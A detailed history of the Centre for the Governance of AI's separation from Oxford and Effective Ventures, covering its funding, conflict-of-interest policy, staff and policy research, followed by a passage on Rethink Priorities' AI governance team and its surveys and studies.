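Recusal works well in this example because a ranking is a single decision and everyone can see who has an interest in it. It does less to address ofer's worry about what GovAI might avoid. The leader of a research organization influences it largely by choosing its questions and staff. If researchers never propose a study because they expect the leader to dislike it, he has no decision to recuse himself from.

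GovAI's cautious record does not settle the matter either. GovAI was already cautious before Dafoe took his job at DeepMind, so the job cannot have caused the caution. But when an organization seldom takes sides on regulation, outsiders would find it hard to notice if a company had made it even more reluctant.

In the original comment, ofer mistakenly claimed that Alphabet had a legal duty to try to maximize its share price. ofer withdrew this claim in January 2022 as somewhere between inaccurate and wrong, after looking into Alphabet's voting rights and its directors' duties. The objection holds without the claim, because DeepMind paid Dafoe and had a commercial interest in the rules that GovAI studied.

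By the relaunch, Dafoe's role was smaller than GovAI had planned in June. Garfinkel led the organization, and Dafoe, as president, advised it and collaborated on research. GovAI did not present the change as a response to the criticism. Dafoe by then led DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team, which may have left him little time to run a second organization.

GovAI also published a policy on conflicts of interest and asked ofer to comment on it. In a later version, GovAI discusses Dafoe's two roles and asks staff and affiliates to withdraw from any decision in which they have a moderate or strong conflict. If the conflict is strong, they must also keep their opinions to themselves. The policy does not specify who decides how strong a conflict is.

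GovAI made its policy on donations a little clearer. At first it wrote that it did not currently accept money from "private companies". The commenter asked whether this included publicly traded companies, and argued for a lasting ban because even the possibility of future funding could influence GovAI. The later version excludes all for-profit organizations, including publicly traded ones, but still applies only "currently", so GovAI could change the policy.

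Another suggestion was to require unanimous board approval for money from outside effective altruism. GovAI's later policy contains no such rule. The proposal assumed that money from within the movement was safe, although GovAI relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its income and might hesitate to publish research that displeased the foundation.

GovAI's annual report originally named the donor who gave through Effective Giving. After ofer asked for more information, GovAI removed the name, explaining that the donor preferred to remain anonymous. It described the donor only as a nonprofit whose own money came from outside the AI industry, a claim outsiders could not check.

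Independence from the sponsor could make the conflict of interest more serious. Dafoe, a DeepMind employee, chaired the advisory board, which was supposed to take over the trustees' legal authority. Under that plan, the board he chaired would no longer only advise GovAI. It would appoint the director, approve the budget and have the power to overrule the director, so recusal would matter more.

### How the FTX collapse affected GovAI's sponsor

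GovAI's sponsor was growing quickly when GovAI joined it. The sponsor's income rose from £18.7 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million the following year, according to *Effective Ventures Foundation*, a summary on the website Open Charities. One of the sponsor's funders was the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

In November 2022 the FTX Foundation filed for bankruptcy protection. The next month the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into Effective Ventures. The charity later settled with FTX's bankruptcy estate, agreeing to pay £3.34 million in return for the estate giving up all possible claims against it. The charity's annual income fell to £62 million by June 2023 and to £31.7 million a year later.

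GovAI's published lists of its main funders do not include the FTX Foundation, so GovAI probably did not lose a major grant. But it was exposed through its sponsor, which held its money and employed its staff. The settlement alone cost more than GovAI spent in the year to June 2024.

Effective Ventures missed the deadline for filing its 2022 accounts. In the Forum discussion *Why have CEA Effective Ventures Foundation not filed*, a new board member attributed the delay to the inquiry but admitted not knowing the exact reason. The Charity Commission published the inquiry's findings in May 2024, concluding that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly after the collapse, protected the charity's funds and complied with their legal duties.

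Six months before that, in November 2023, the trustees had decided to turn all their sponsored projects into independent organizations and take on no new ones. In their report, they said this would best serve the charity's purposes and did not blame FTX. The timing suggests a connection, since the decision came a year after the bankruptcy, when several trustees had resigned or were about to. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, a public statement, also covered both the settlement and the plan to release the projects.

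GovAI had always intended to leave, but FTX may have made leaving more urgent. GovAI had not completed its exit in the two years before the trustees' decision, but it did so within a year afterwards. The inquiry might have slowed the process, but two other projects, Longview Philanthropy and BlueDot Impact, left in February 2024 while it was still open.

### A charity of its own

GovAI completed its separation from its sponsor, Effective Ventures, on 15 November 2024, a little over three years after its relaunch. Effective Ventures had kept GovAI's money in a restricted fund, which it could use only for the purpose donors intended. Its accounts for the last two years show how it wound up the fund.

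| GovAI's fund at Effective Ventures | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at the start | £1,231,044 | £1,127,250 |
| Income | £2,515,679 | £280,608 |
| Spending | £2,446,738 | £1,402,609 |
| Transfers to other funds | £172,735 | £5,249 |
| Balance at the end | £1,127,250 | £0 |

The income figures are lower than what donors gave, because Effective Ventures subtracted its charges for central services from the income of the projects that used them. The final year's spending is high for four and a half months. At the previous year's rate, GovAI would have spent about £920,000 by mid-November. The extra £480,000 or so could reflect a larger team, money the sponsor passed to the new charity, or both.

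Charity Navigator lists the new American organization, Centre for the Governance of AI Inc, in New York as a 501(c)(3), the same tax status as Rethink Priorities. The date of its tax exemption may differ from the date of the separation, but GovAI no longer answered to the trustees of Effective Ventures from 15 November 2024.

After GovAI left Oxford, Open Philanthropy remained its main funder. It gave GovAI two general support grants totaling $1 million in November 2024 and almost $3 million more in February 2025.

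## GovAI's staff, research and audience after independence

GovAI's core team had ten members when it relaunched in October 2021. By May 2024 it listed 25 staff and was publishing much more for governments and AI companies. Leaving Oxford had freed GovAI from the hiring freeze. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 sharply increased interest in AI policy, so the change was not due to the new structure alone.

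### More people around a core of the same size

At the relaunch, GovAI named Garfinkel, Dafoe and eight others as its core team and listed 18 affiliates separately. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) lists the staff as of May 2024, with the same number of core researchers as the relaunch list.

| | October 2021 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Core researchers, including the director | 8 | 8 |
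| Research scholars on one-year posts | 0 | 9 |
| Strategy, operations and support staff | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 25 |

Dafoe counts as a researcher here because he still collaborated on projects. Alexis Carlier, the head of strategy, counts as support staff, although he also published papers. Classifying either man differently would change the first figure by one. GovAI reported nine core researchers for 2020, when it was still at Oxford, so its core research team did not grow in the first two and a half years of independence.

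GovAI added the research scholars and hired a head of operations, a recruitment specialist and someone to run its fellowships. In 2021 it had expected a nonprofit to need much less administration, but by 2024 about a third of its people did work other than research. GovAI now had to do some of the work that Oxford's offices had done, although its sponsor, Effective Ventures, still handled some of the legal and financial work.

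GovAI also became the main employer of most of its team, which it had not planned. In the comments on *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI's representative expected most collaborators to be employed elsewhere. At the relaunch, several core members were employed elsewhere, including Dafoe, Garfinkel and the economist Anton Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia. By May 2024, only three of the 25 team members had their main jobs elsewhere: Korinek; Robert Trager, who by then directed an AI governance initiative at Oxford; and Lennart Heim, who had just moved to the think tank RAND.

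Four of the ten people from the relaunch were no longer at GovAI in 2024. One of them, Anne le Roux, had helped arrange the exit from Oxford and left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to the president of Anthropic, an AI company. Emma Bluemke, who had managed GovAI's research for about two years, also went to Anthropic.

### What GovAI credited to leaving Oxford

At the relaunch, GovAI advertised for a chief of staff, who would take over many of the director's duties and report only to him. By 2024 the post was held by Georg Arndt, who had been a project manager at FHI in Oxford. Now independent, GovAI could create the post without asking the faculty for an exception to its hiring freeze.

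GovAI also let people work outside Oxford. Most of its staff were still there in August 2022, but Markus Anderljung, its head of policy, lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. GovAI told applicants for its policy team that they could join him there, come to Oxford or work remotely. This may have been easier for a nonprofit than for a university faculty, but GovAI did not say so.

The gains GovAI expected from its departure were more general. At the relaunch, it wrote that the flexibility of a nonprofit would allow more "field-building", which means training people for AI governance and connecting them. In his note on 2021, Garfinkel added that its new flexibility would lead GovAI to explore more policy development. GovAI carried out only some of these plans, and its report for 2023 mentions neither the annual conference nor the student prizes.

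The seasonal fellowship, a three-month research stay for newcomers to the field, grew the most. Before it became independent, GovAI had already planned to take applications for a fellowship at Oxford in spring 2021. Bluemke developed the programme from a loosely organized group of four into a large one, with 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023. GovAI also hosted 13 research scholars between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2024.

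These programmes mattered more than usual because few people had experience in AI governance. Of the first research scholars, one later led a team at the British think tank Demos, another headed a major workstream at RAND, and a third founded an organization for dialogue between American and Chinese researchers. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), former fellows estimated on average that the programme had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. These figures are weak evidence of the programme's effect, because the fellows were guessing what would have happened without it and people already likely to succeed had a better chance of being selected.

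### The policy team

GovAI announced its policy team in August 2022, nine months after the relaunch and three months before ChatGPT's release. Anderljung led the team of three, with Jonas Schuett specializing in corporate governance and Heim in compute governance.

GovAI set up the team because it saw too little rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years to prepare for advanced AI. The team began with three subjects:

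- compute governance, including whether control over computing power could help governments to identify high-risk systems and have experts examine them;
- the internal governance of AI companies, such as how a board of directors should oversee management;
- regulation, including whether laws should apply to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses.

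The team proposed several ways of working on these subjects. Members could start from a desirable outcome, such as an effective international treaty, and work backwards to what a government should do now. They could also prepare for a particular event, such as a US government decision to invest in AI on the scale of the Apollo space programme. They expected to spend some time advocating their recommendations but to leave most of the advocacy to others.

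Schuett and Heim are the best examples of people the faculty's rules might have kept out of research posts. Schuett, a lawyer, was still working on his doctorate in 2024. Heim had what GovAI calls "limited experience" when he joined through a winter fellowship, and he later became a research scholar and then a staff researcher. Even with the credentials FHI required, each would have needed an exception to the hiring freeze.

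This is still an inference, because GovAI never said that Oxford would have turned them down. FHI had found ways to employ people with unusual careers, including Anderljung, who had been a consultant at the accounting firm EY before he worked at FHI as GovAI's project manager. Schuett was already a GovAI affiliate at the relaunch, so the two could have continued to work together without a job offer. But a person with another job could not have given the policy team as much time.

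### What GovAI published before and after the exit

GovAI's report for 2021 is a good baseline because most of the research it lists came from the Oxford period. GovAI published the report after leaving Oxford, but only four of the 24 papers and reports in it are dated after October. The next list for comparison covers the 15 months from January 2023 to March 2024.

The counts below include each paper, report or article once and leave out work that GovAI listed as its affiliates' own. Each is assigned one main audience, judged from its title, where it was published and GovAI's summary, if there is one. Work on measures that states could take counts as written for governments, work on the practices of AI companies or researchers counts as written for AI developers and researchers, and everything else counts as written for scholars and general readers.

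| Type of output | 2021 (12 months) | January 2023 to March 2024 (15 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and reports | 24 | 37 |
| – for governments | 5 | 12 |
| – for AI developers and researchers | 6 | 12 |
| – for scholars and general readers | 13 | 13 |
| Formal advice to governments | 0 | 7 |
| Blog and forum posts | 3 | 10 |
| Separately listed opinion articles | 0 | 5 |
| Talks, podcasts and courses | 7 | Not listed |

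The second list has 59 items, excluding talks, slightly fewer than the "over 60" that GovAI claimed. Its 37 papers work out to about 30 a year, roughly a quarter more than in 2021, while the team grew much faster. The number of papers had also been rising at Oxford, from 17 in 2020, though three papers appear in both the 2020 and 2021 lists because GovAI counted them once as forthcoming and again on publication.

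As in 2018, the counts include work by people outside GovAI's team. In its 2021 list, GovAI summarized 16 papers that it had led or whose first authors were on its team. It listed the other eight without summaries because its people had only contributed to them. GovAI dropped this distinction in the later list, which includes papers with dozens of authors from many institutions.

The readership changed more than the number of papers. Papers for governments or for AI developers and researchers rose from 11 of 24 (46%) to 24 of 37 (65%). However, many papers could belong in more than one row, and moving two doubtful papers in each list would narrow the gap to about five percentage points, so the percentages alone are weak evidence of a change.

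The subjects of GovAI's papers are clearer evidence of the change. In 2021 they included how states build reputations for resolve and make threats credible, topics from Dafoe's earlier career in political science that do not depend on AI. Even the papers for people in AI that year were mostly about the conduct of research, such as how conferences should ask authors to consider the ethics of their work. In 2023 GovAI's papers covered internal audits at AI companies, risk management under the European Union's AI Act and technical alternatives to export controls on chips.

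GovAI's short pieces also reached different readers. All three posts in the 2021 list appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, while the later opinion articles ran in outlets read by people in government and foreign policy, such as *Foreign Affairs*, *Foreign Policy* and *Lawfare*. GovAI's researchers had already written for *The Washington Post* and *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, when it was still at Oxford, and that year the centre also sent the European Commission recommendations on its AI strategy.

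### The case for regulating frontier AI

GovAI's best-known policy paper of 2023 was *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Korinek and 21 others. They argued that the most capable models are unusually hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a released model, and capabilities are hard to contain once they start to spread.

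Suppose a company tests a new model and finds nothing alarming. After its release, users discover that the model can help them break into hospital computer systems. The company adds safeguards, but some users get around them. If someone has copied the model, the company cannot correct or withdraw that copy. A regulator that waits for the first attack on a hospital would therefore act too late.

Anderljung and his co-authors called industry self-regulation an important first step, but thought governments would also have to help create standards and make sure companies complied with them. Their options included a supervisory authority with the power to enforce the standards and a requirement that companies get a license for some of their work on frontier models. They also proposed a first set of safety standards.

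One objection to licences is that they may protect the companies that can most easily afford them. A large developer can pay lawyers and safety testers out of its revenue, while a small competitor may have to give up. The objection is stronger because some of the paper's authors had ties to large developers. In its 2020 report, GovAI had listed Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe as working at OpenAI and Tantum Collins at DeepMind. Such authors know how companies build and release frontier models, which makes the technical argument more credible, but their employers might have gained from some of the rules they discussed.

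A second objection is that such regulation may not work for long. In a later paper on how society could adapt to AI, Anderljung and four colleagues pointed out that controlling which systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows, and that it also hampers beneficial uses. They still supported regulation but wanted society to prepare for harmful uses as well, for example through better defences against cyberterrorism. GovAI listed this paper among its work on the limits of frontier regulation.

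The second objection is especially serious for openly released models, because anyone can download them. In another 2023 GovAI report, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler and their co-authors found that open release had brought large net benefits, but argued that the risks of some models in the near future might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They advised developers and standard-setting bodies as well as governments.

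### A survey of experts

The policy team and its colleagues also studied what AI companies should do voluntarily. In May 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and five others published *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a survey about the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that would match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. The 51 experts surveyed came from these companies, universities and civil society.

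The experts considered 50 statements about what the companies should do and broadly agreed on many of them. For example, 98% supported safety restrictions on how people may use a model and "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In a group of 51, that would be all but one person.

The result showed officials that people inside and outside the companies supported many of the same safeguards, but it was less useful for deciding how strict those safeguards should be. Experts can agree that companies should test their models but disagree about who should do the testing, how much companies should spend on it or what result should stop a release. These questions tend to divide people more because the answers can cost companies money.

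The researchers had also chosen the respondents for their expertise, so the survey did not measure opinion among AI researchers in general. GovAI had surveyed that broader group while at Oxford, and in May 2021 it published the views of 524 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. The later survey had a tenth as many respondents, but its questions covered specific practices that a company could adopt or a regulator could require.

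### Who used the work

The best evidence that GovAI reached officials is that a government and a legislature each gave someone from GovAI a chance to influence its work. In 2022 the UK Cabinet Office, which coordinates government policy, took Anderljung on secondment, a temporary loan from his employer. On 1 November 2023 Korinek submitted a written statement on AI and jobs to a US Senate forum. Neither case shows that officials followed the advice.

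GovAI says that in 2023 it wrote several memos for UK officials, lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and contributed remarks at the world's first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted. Garfinkel and Anderljung also met policymakers in Washington. Outsiders cannot easily judge how useful any of this was, since the memos and conversations were mostly private.

Six of GovAI's seven published items of advice were for US authorities, although GovAI said it was most closely involved with the UK. At least four were responses to open requests for comment from American agencies. Anyone could respond, so these documents are evidence that GovAI tried to reach officials, but not that officials paid particular attention.

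*Frontier AI Regulation* has the best-documented audience of the 2023 papers. GovAI links to testimony in both houses of the US Congress that cites the paper, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's to the Senate's judiciary committee in July 2023. GovAI also points to a citation in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which experts prepared with the involvement of thirty countries.

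These citations are less independent of one another than they seem. Bengio also chaired the scientific report, and its project manager, Ben Clifford, was a research scholar at GovAI. The report's citation may still be deserved, but it cannot count as the judgment of people with no previous connection to GovAI.

Government interest in a subject does not show GovAI's influence either. GovAI studied "know your customer" rules, which would require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, as banks do, and could reveal whether someone was training a dangerous model. GovAI wrote that the US government was now exploring such measures, citing an official US document from January 2021. That document predates GovAI's paper by more than two years, so GovAI did not originate the government's interest, though it may have helped to develop the idea.

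GovAI also said that its report on open release formed the basis of a forthcoming publication by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and that participants in the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act referred to the report. Such a reference would show that the report reached people negotiating the law before they finished, but not whether they agreed with it or changed the law because of it.

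Before GovAI left the Future of Humanity Institute, its clearest results were outside government. It said that its proposal for AI companies to share exceptionally large profits had inspired a programme at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group. Its work on how AI systems could cooperate led to a $15 million foundation for research on the subject. GovAI's research had therefore already led people to act while it was at Oxford, and the main change after 2021 was in who used its work.

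### Independence or demand

GovAI began moving towards policy before it left Oxford. In a reply to the commenter ofer on the announcement of the exit, GovAI's representative wrote that its concrete research for policymakers had increased over "the past 1-2 years". The representative gave three reasons: the field was maturing, policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some people at GovAI were interested in more practical work. All three could still have applied if GovAI had stayed at the university.

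The representative's examples support this account. They include three pieces of work from 2020: a report on the profit-sharing proposal, an analysis of how national security could affect antitrust decisions about AI companies, and the submission to the European Commission. The representative was answering a question about whether DeepMind would influence GovAI's research, so they had no obvious reason to play down the benefits of independence.

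ChatGPT then greatly increased the demand for such work, and governments would have needed advice even if GovAI had stayed at Oxford. Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's report on 2023 that policymakers had "quite abruptly" awakened to the possibility that AI could transform society. That year the UK founded its AI Safety Institute, President Biden issued a long executive order on AI, and the EU was finishing its AI Act.

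Applications for the fellowship rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, as more people heard of AI governance and many mid-career professionals wanted to move into it. A change in GovAI's legal form cannot explain the increase, because GovAI was a sponsored project of Effective Ventures for nearly all of that time.

However, demand does not explain the policy team, because GovAI announced it before ChatGPT's release. The earlier growth of policy research could have led to such a team at Oxford, but the hiring freeze would have made it hard to recruit one or to fill the other posts that GovAI added before FHI closed.

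Independence probably mattered most for hiring, because it let GovAI expand when governments wanted more advice and Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for it. The growing interest in regulation better explains what the new staff wrote about and why officials wanted to read it. GovAI could have answered fewer requests in 2023 without the new researchers, and it might have struggled to justify so many posts if interest had not surged.

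*Frontier AI Regulation* shows how much GovAI still benefited from its years at Oxford. Nine of the paper's 24 authors had been on GovAI's core team or among its affiliates at the relaunch. GovAI had built these relationships within the university and kept them when it left. A new nonprofit with the same budget and freedom to hire would not have had them.

### GovAI in 2025 and 2026

GovAI has grown even faster since it separated from Effective Ventures in November 2024. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI had 40 full-time staff, including visitors, at the end of 2025, up from around 30 a year earlier. Six more people were due to join in January 2026. The research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, and GovAI wanted to expand it by another 25–50% in 2026.

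GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2024 and about three times the $3.9 million it spent in 2023. Part of the increase was the one-off cost of fitting out an office in London, where it moved from Oxford in April 2025. It has also been setting up an office in Washington, a plan that began with its 2024 attempt to reach more US policymakers. GovAI had expected full independence to make a global presence easier, but larger grants also helped.

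As GovAI has grown, its fellowship has expanded much more than its output of papers. GovAI lists 28 papers and reports for 2025, slightly below its annual rate in 2023 and early 2024, although it calls 2025 its most productive research year. The number of fellows rose from 36 in 2024 to 74 or 81 in 2025 (GovAI gives both figures), and about 18,000 people applied. Around 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish.

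GovAI's research now covers a wider range of questions. Its risk management team studies the safety policies of AI companies, while another team models particular threats. In December 2025 Luca Righetti, who started the threat modelling team, published an estimate of how AI could affect bioterrorism. In one scenario, AI raised the share of science graduates who could produce a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the annual probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. The median estimates from six subject experts and five skilled forecasters were similar, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

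Other researchers study AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and the economic effects of AI. GovAI found that a large data centre would cost about as much in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, so lower costs alone probably did not explain American companies' interest in building there. Its plans for 2026 include work on the military use of AI and on what happens when AI systems automate AI research.

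GovAI continues to work closely with the institutions it studies. Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. GovAI's researchers also advise AI companies on their safety policies. Dafoe, who works for one of those companies, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy have left GovAI's board, which now includes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI manager who criticized the institute's dealings with Oxford. In June 2025 GovAI chose Abraham Rowe, a former chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities, as its new director of operations.

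## Rethink Priorities' AI team before the launch of IAPS

Rethink Priorities (RP) started its AI Governance and Strategy (AIGS) team in late 2021, around the time GovAI relaunched outside Oxford. Over the next year and a half, still under RP's name, the team moved from studying broad strategic questions for funders and other researchers towards advising on regulation, export controls and the conduct of AI companies.

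### A team for people already in the field

AI governance had been a sideline at RP. An earlier staff list shows two researchers working on it, Michael Aird, who also worked on nuclear war, and Linch Zhang, who also worked on forecasting. Aird, a former teacher and stand-up comedian who had done research at FHI, went on to lead the new team. By 2023 he was leading it with Amanda El-Dakhakhni.

Rethink Priorities set up the team at the request of what it called "key stakeholders" in effective altruism. In March 2022, after an initial contract, Open Philanthropy awarded $2,728,319 over two years to expand the research. It later granted $154,801 for work on hardware security features. The three awards total about $3.5 million.

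By November 2022 the team had 12 people, including fellows on temporary posts, contractors and a research assistant. In June 2023 it had 11 staff. The first figure includes contractors and the second probably does not, so the team may not have shrunk.

The team's early readers were mostly people who already worked on AI governance or funded it. In 2022 the team ran a retreat on long-term AI strategy for about 35 leading researchers and practitioners, and afterwards summarized their views on about 30 strategic topics. Attendees rated the retreat as many times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done. Because they had chosen to attend, their ratings are weak evidence of the retreat's value, but they suggest that the team knew what this group wanted.

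Much of the team's other work stayed private. Some of it contained information the researchers thought could be dangerous to spread, and some was quick work for one client that was not worth rewriting for publication.

The team was already interested in policy in 2022. It was building a database of proposals for the US government, studying whether the United States and China could agree on AI safety measures, and looking into ways to monitor who holds advanced chips. It also tried to persuade mainstream think tanks to take on policy research that it considered valuable and might have published itself.

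### The survey on intermediate goals

Longtermists, who give priority to humanity's long-run future, wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe but disagreed about which smaller achievements would make one less likely. The team surveyed the field to help resolve this disagreement. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance, helped develop it.

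Max Räuker and Aird sent Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 replies (47%). They defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. Their example from global health was the development of better or cheaper malaria vaccines. In AI governance, stronger security at AI companies would be an intermediate goal, while paying for a security audit of one company would be a project.

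The respondents considered 53 such goals, said how they would feel about funders supporting each one, and could suggest others. They also described their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Two further questions covered how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was and when they expected transformative AI.

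A funder can learn from a survey like this which ideas experienced people would welcome, but not whether any of the goals would reduce the risk, because answering the questions gave respondents no new evidence about the future. The 122 people who did not answer may also have had different views.

Räuker and Aird left the results out of the announcement they posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023 (MichaelA and MaxRa 2023). Readers had to request access to the summary and follow a policy on sharing it. Aird approved every request, usually within a day. In July he opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because he had changed his mind about the risks and benefits, and partly because so many people had asked for access that the folder had apparently reached its limit for individual users.

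In a comment on Rethink Priorities' LessWrong post of the survey, a team member regretted that it had taken place before ChatGPT's release and the political openings that followed, and expected later readers to notice odd omissions. The team member still thought it was a good overview for people with some knowledge of the field, and knew of two training programmes that had put it on their reading lists.

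### Cottier's study of how language models spread

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied how other organizations come to have models similar to a leading AI model after one company has built it. He did most of the work during a fellowship with the AIGS team. He compared GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, with eight similar models. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was a densely activated neural network that learned to predict text and its training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. Seven of the nine models qualified, and he included the other two for comparison.

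Cottier looked for four ways in which a model or the knowledge behind it could spread:

- the developer publishes it;
- another group replicates it, training the same design from scratch and getting within 2% of the original's results;
- researchers make small changes to a known method and get something as good or better;
- two groups arrive at the same idea independently.

He left out theft and leaks because they did not seem to have mattered up to then.

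DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. A group at Meta was the first to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, releasing OPT-175B after 23 months. By then, copying GPT-3 had become much cheaper, according to Cottier's estimates. His 90% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
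| Total computing cost, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost ranges for the two models are wide but do not overlap, so the fall in cost is more reliable than any single figure. Newer chips account for part of the fall. More efficient use of training data could have cut the cost by a further factor of about three.

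The main obstacle for groups that wanted a model like GPT-3 was access to computing power, followed by finding experienced engineers. Cottier estimated that an average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, though the ratio could have been from three to 81. Data and published ideas were much easier to obtain. DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers, but they didn't know how useful such a model would be until OpenAI published its work.

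Using a model was much cheaper than building one. Running BLOOM, an openly available model of similar size, for a day would produce 150 million English words for about $240 of computing. Even the largest deployment Cottier thought viable would cost about a fifth as much as development. He concluded that anyone who wanted to limit the spread of dangerous models should focus on the development stage, and that computing power was the most promising input to control.

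If the cost of reproducing a model falls sevenfold in two years, as Cottier's figures suggest, control over chips can delay the spread of a given capability but may not prevent it for long. His case for controlling computing power rests on the newest models continuing to need far more of it, which would leave most groups some distance behind the leaders.

All three measures Cottier suggested in the study were for AI developers. He thought they should privately discuss the risks of disclosing key ideas, avoid releasing large new datasets openly, and spend more on security. He also assumed that his readers already worried about transformative AI. The study was useful to policymakers, though he did not write it for them.

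### The change of course in 2023

In the summer of 2023 Rethink Priorities published an overview of the AIGS team's strategy as of June. Aird, its main author, wrote it quickly, left out most of his reasoning and warned that some colleagues might disagree. The team had recently narrowed its work to four subjects and had begun serious work on most of them only that spring.

| Workstream | Researchers | Work under way or planned in June 2023 |
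|---|---|---|
| Compute governance | 2 | The effects of US export controls, including China's chance of smuggling in chips; chip features that could restrict dangerous uses |
| China | 1 | AI developments in China and its relations with the West, including unofficial diplomacy on AI risk |
| Lab governance | 3 | Safety measures for the companies that develop frontier AI |
| US regulation | 3 | Advice for organizations and officials trying to influence US policy |

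The lab governance researchers planned to publish recommendations every two to four weeks from mid-August. For each measure, they would describe a version that companies could adopt immediately and a more demanding version for later. For example, a company might begin by keeping records of how people misuse its model, and prepare to shut the model down quickly if tests showed that it had become much more dangerous.

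Aird wanted projects to be shorter in general, large ones to be split into parts, and each person to do one major thing at a time. A study as large as Cottier's would have been an obvious candidate for splitting. Long strategic research was now more likely to be out of date by the time it appeared, although Aird thought faster work would have been a good idea anyway.

He also wanted the team to focus somewhat more on governments and somewhat less on AI companies. Its government work would cover domestic laws and regulation as well as national security. Public and official concern about AI had grown more than he had expected for 2023, and major domestic legislation now seemed more achievable. The team would spend more time advocating particular proposals, but still spend most of its time working out which ones were best. This required a stronger "brand" and more connections with people who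 mattered to AI governance but were outside its network.

The policy database is a small example of the change. In late 2022 RP intended it to record how far longtermists agreed on each proposal. When Aird described the database in June 2023, he mentioned the proposals' expected impact, their feasibility and how the government could carry them out, but not how far longtermists agreed on them. RP launched it that summer as AIPolicyIdeas.com, for policy practitioners as well as researchers.

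Aird called most of these changes small or moderate and expected that the team might reverse some of them. But they include most of what one would expect from a new policy think tank, and the team made them while it was an ordinary part of RP. It was still using the AIGS name in September 2023. The turn to policy therefore came before the new name and may well have led to it, since a team that wants to persuade strangers has more reason to care about its name.

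### RP's name and reputation

Participants came closest to documenting a limit when they wrote about the team's reputation. For the three months after June 2023, the US regulation researchers planned to advise contacts at think tanks, technical organizations and government bodies who had the "mainstream credibility to influence policy directly". The team evidently thought it did not yet have enough of that credibility itself, and its wish for a stronger brand also suggests this.

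In a comment on *Rethink Priorities’ 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps* (kierangreig, 2023), a reader asked why RP no longer listed any AI governance staff. Peter Wildeford, RP's co-founder, replied in May 2024 that the former team members were working "under a new banner that is better positioned" to have the impact RP wanted. RP's leadership therefore saw a reputational advantage in the new name, at least in retrospect.

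Neither Aird nor Wildeford explained what was wrong with the old name. The obvious guess is that RP's work on animals was the problem. RP's highlights for 2023 listed AI governance alongside foundational research on shrimp welfare, which might have confused a congressional aide who looked up the publisher of a paper on chip smuggling. The collapse of FTX is another possible reason. RP's General Longtermism team, a sister of the AIGS team, had worked closely with FTX's charitable fund, and RP's leaders had to publish a statement about the collapse. Both explanations are inferences, because neither man mentions an official who ignored the team's work for either reason.

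A simpler explanation is that the team was new. Most of its workstreams were only a few months old in June 2023, and it would have had few contacts in Washington whatever it was called.

RP had argued in 2022 that working on several causes helped it build reputation and relationships. This is more plausible for its reputation with funders and charities, who valued its research on one cause and then commissioned work on another. A good report on fish farming would do less to recommend RP to someone drafting an AI bill.

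### Readers, review and competing causes

RP documented that its usual audience was narrow. In 2022, it most often hoped to have an effect by influencing Open Philanthropy, and the AIGS team wrote for the same audience.

The work of RP's animal welfare staff is good evidence against the inference that RP's range of causes kept the AI team from reaching officials. In 2022, the animal welfare staff sent three public comments on insect farming to government agencies in the United States and the United Kingdom. They also spoke to a committee of Chile's Chamber of Deputies about recognizing animals as sentient in law, and advised an aide to a Washington, D.C., council member on rodent control. If RP could do this work, its structure did not rule out policy work on AI. Open Philanthropy's commission probably shaped the AI team's early audience more than RP's other causes did.

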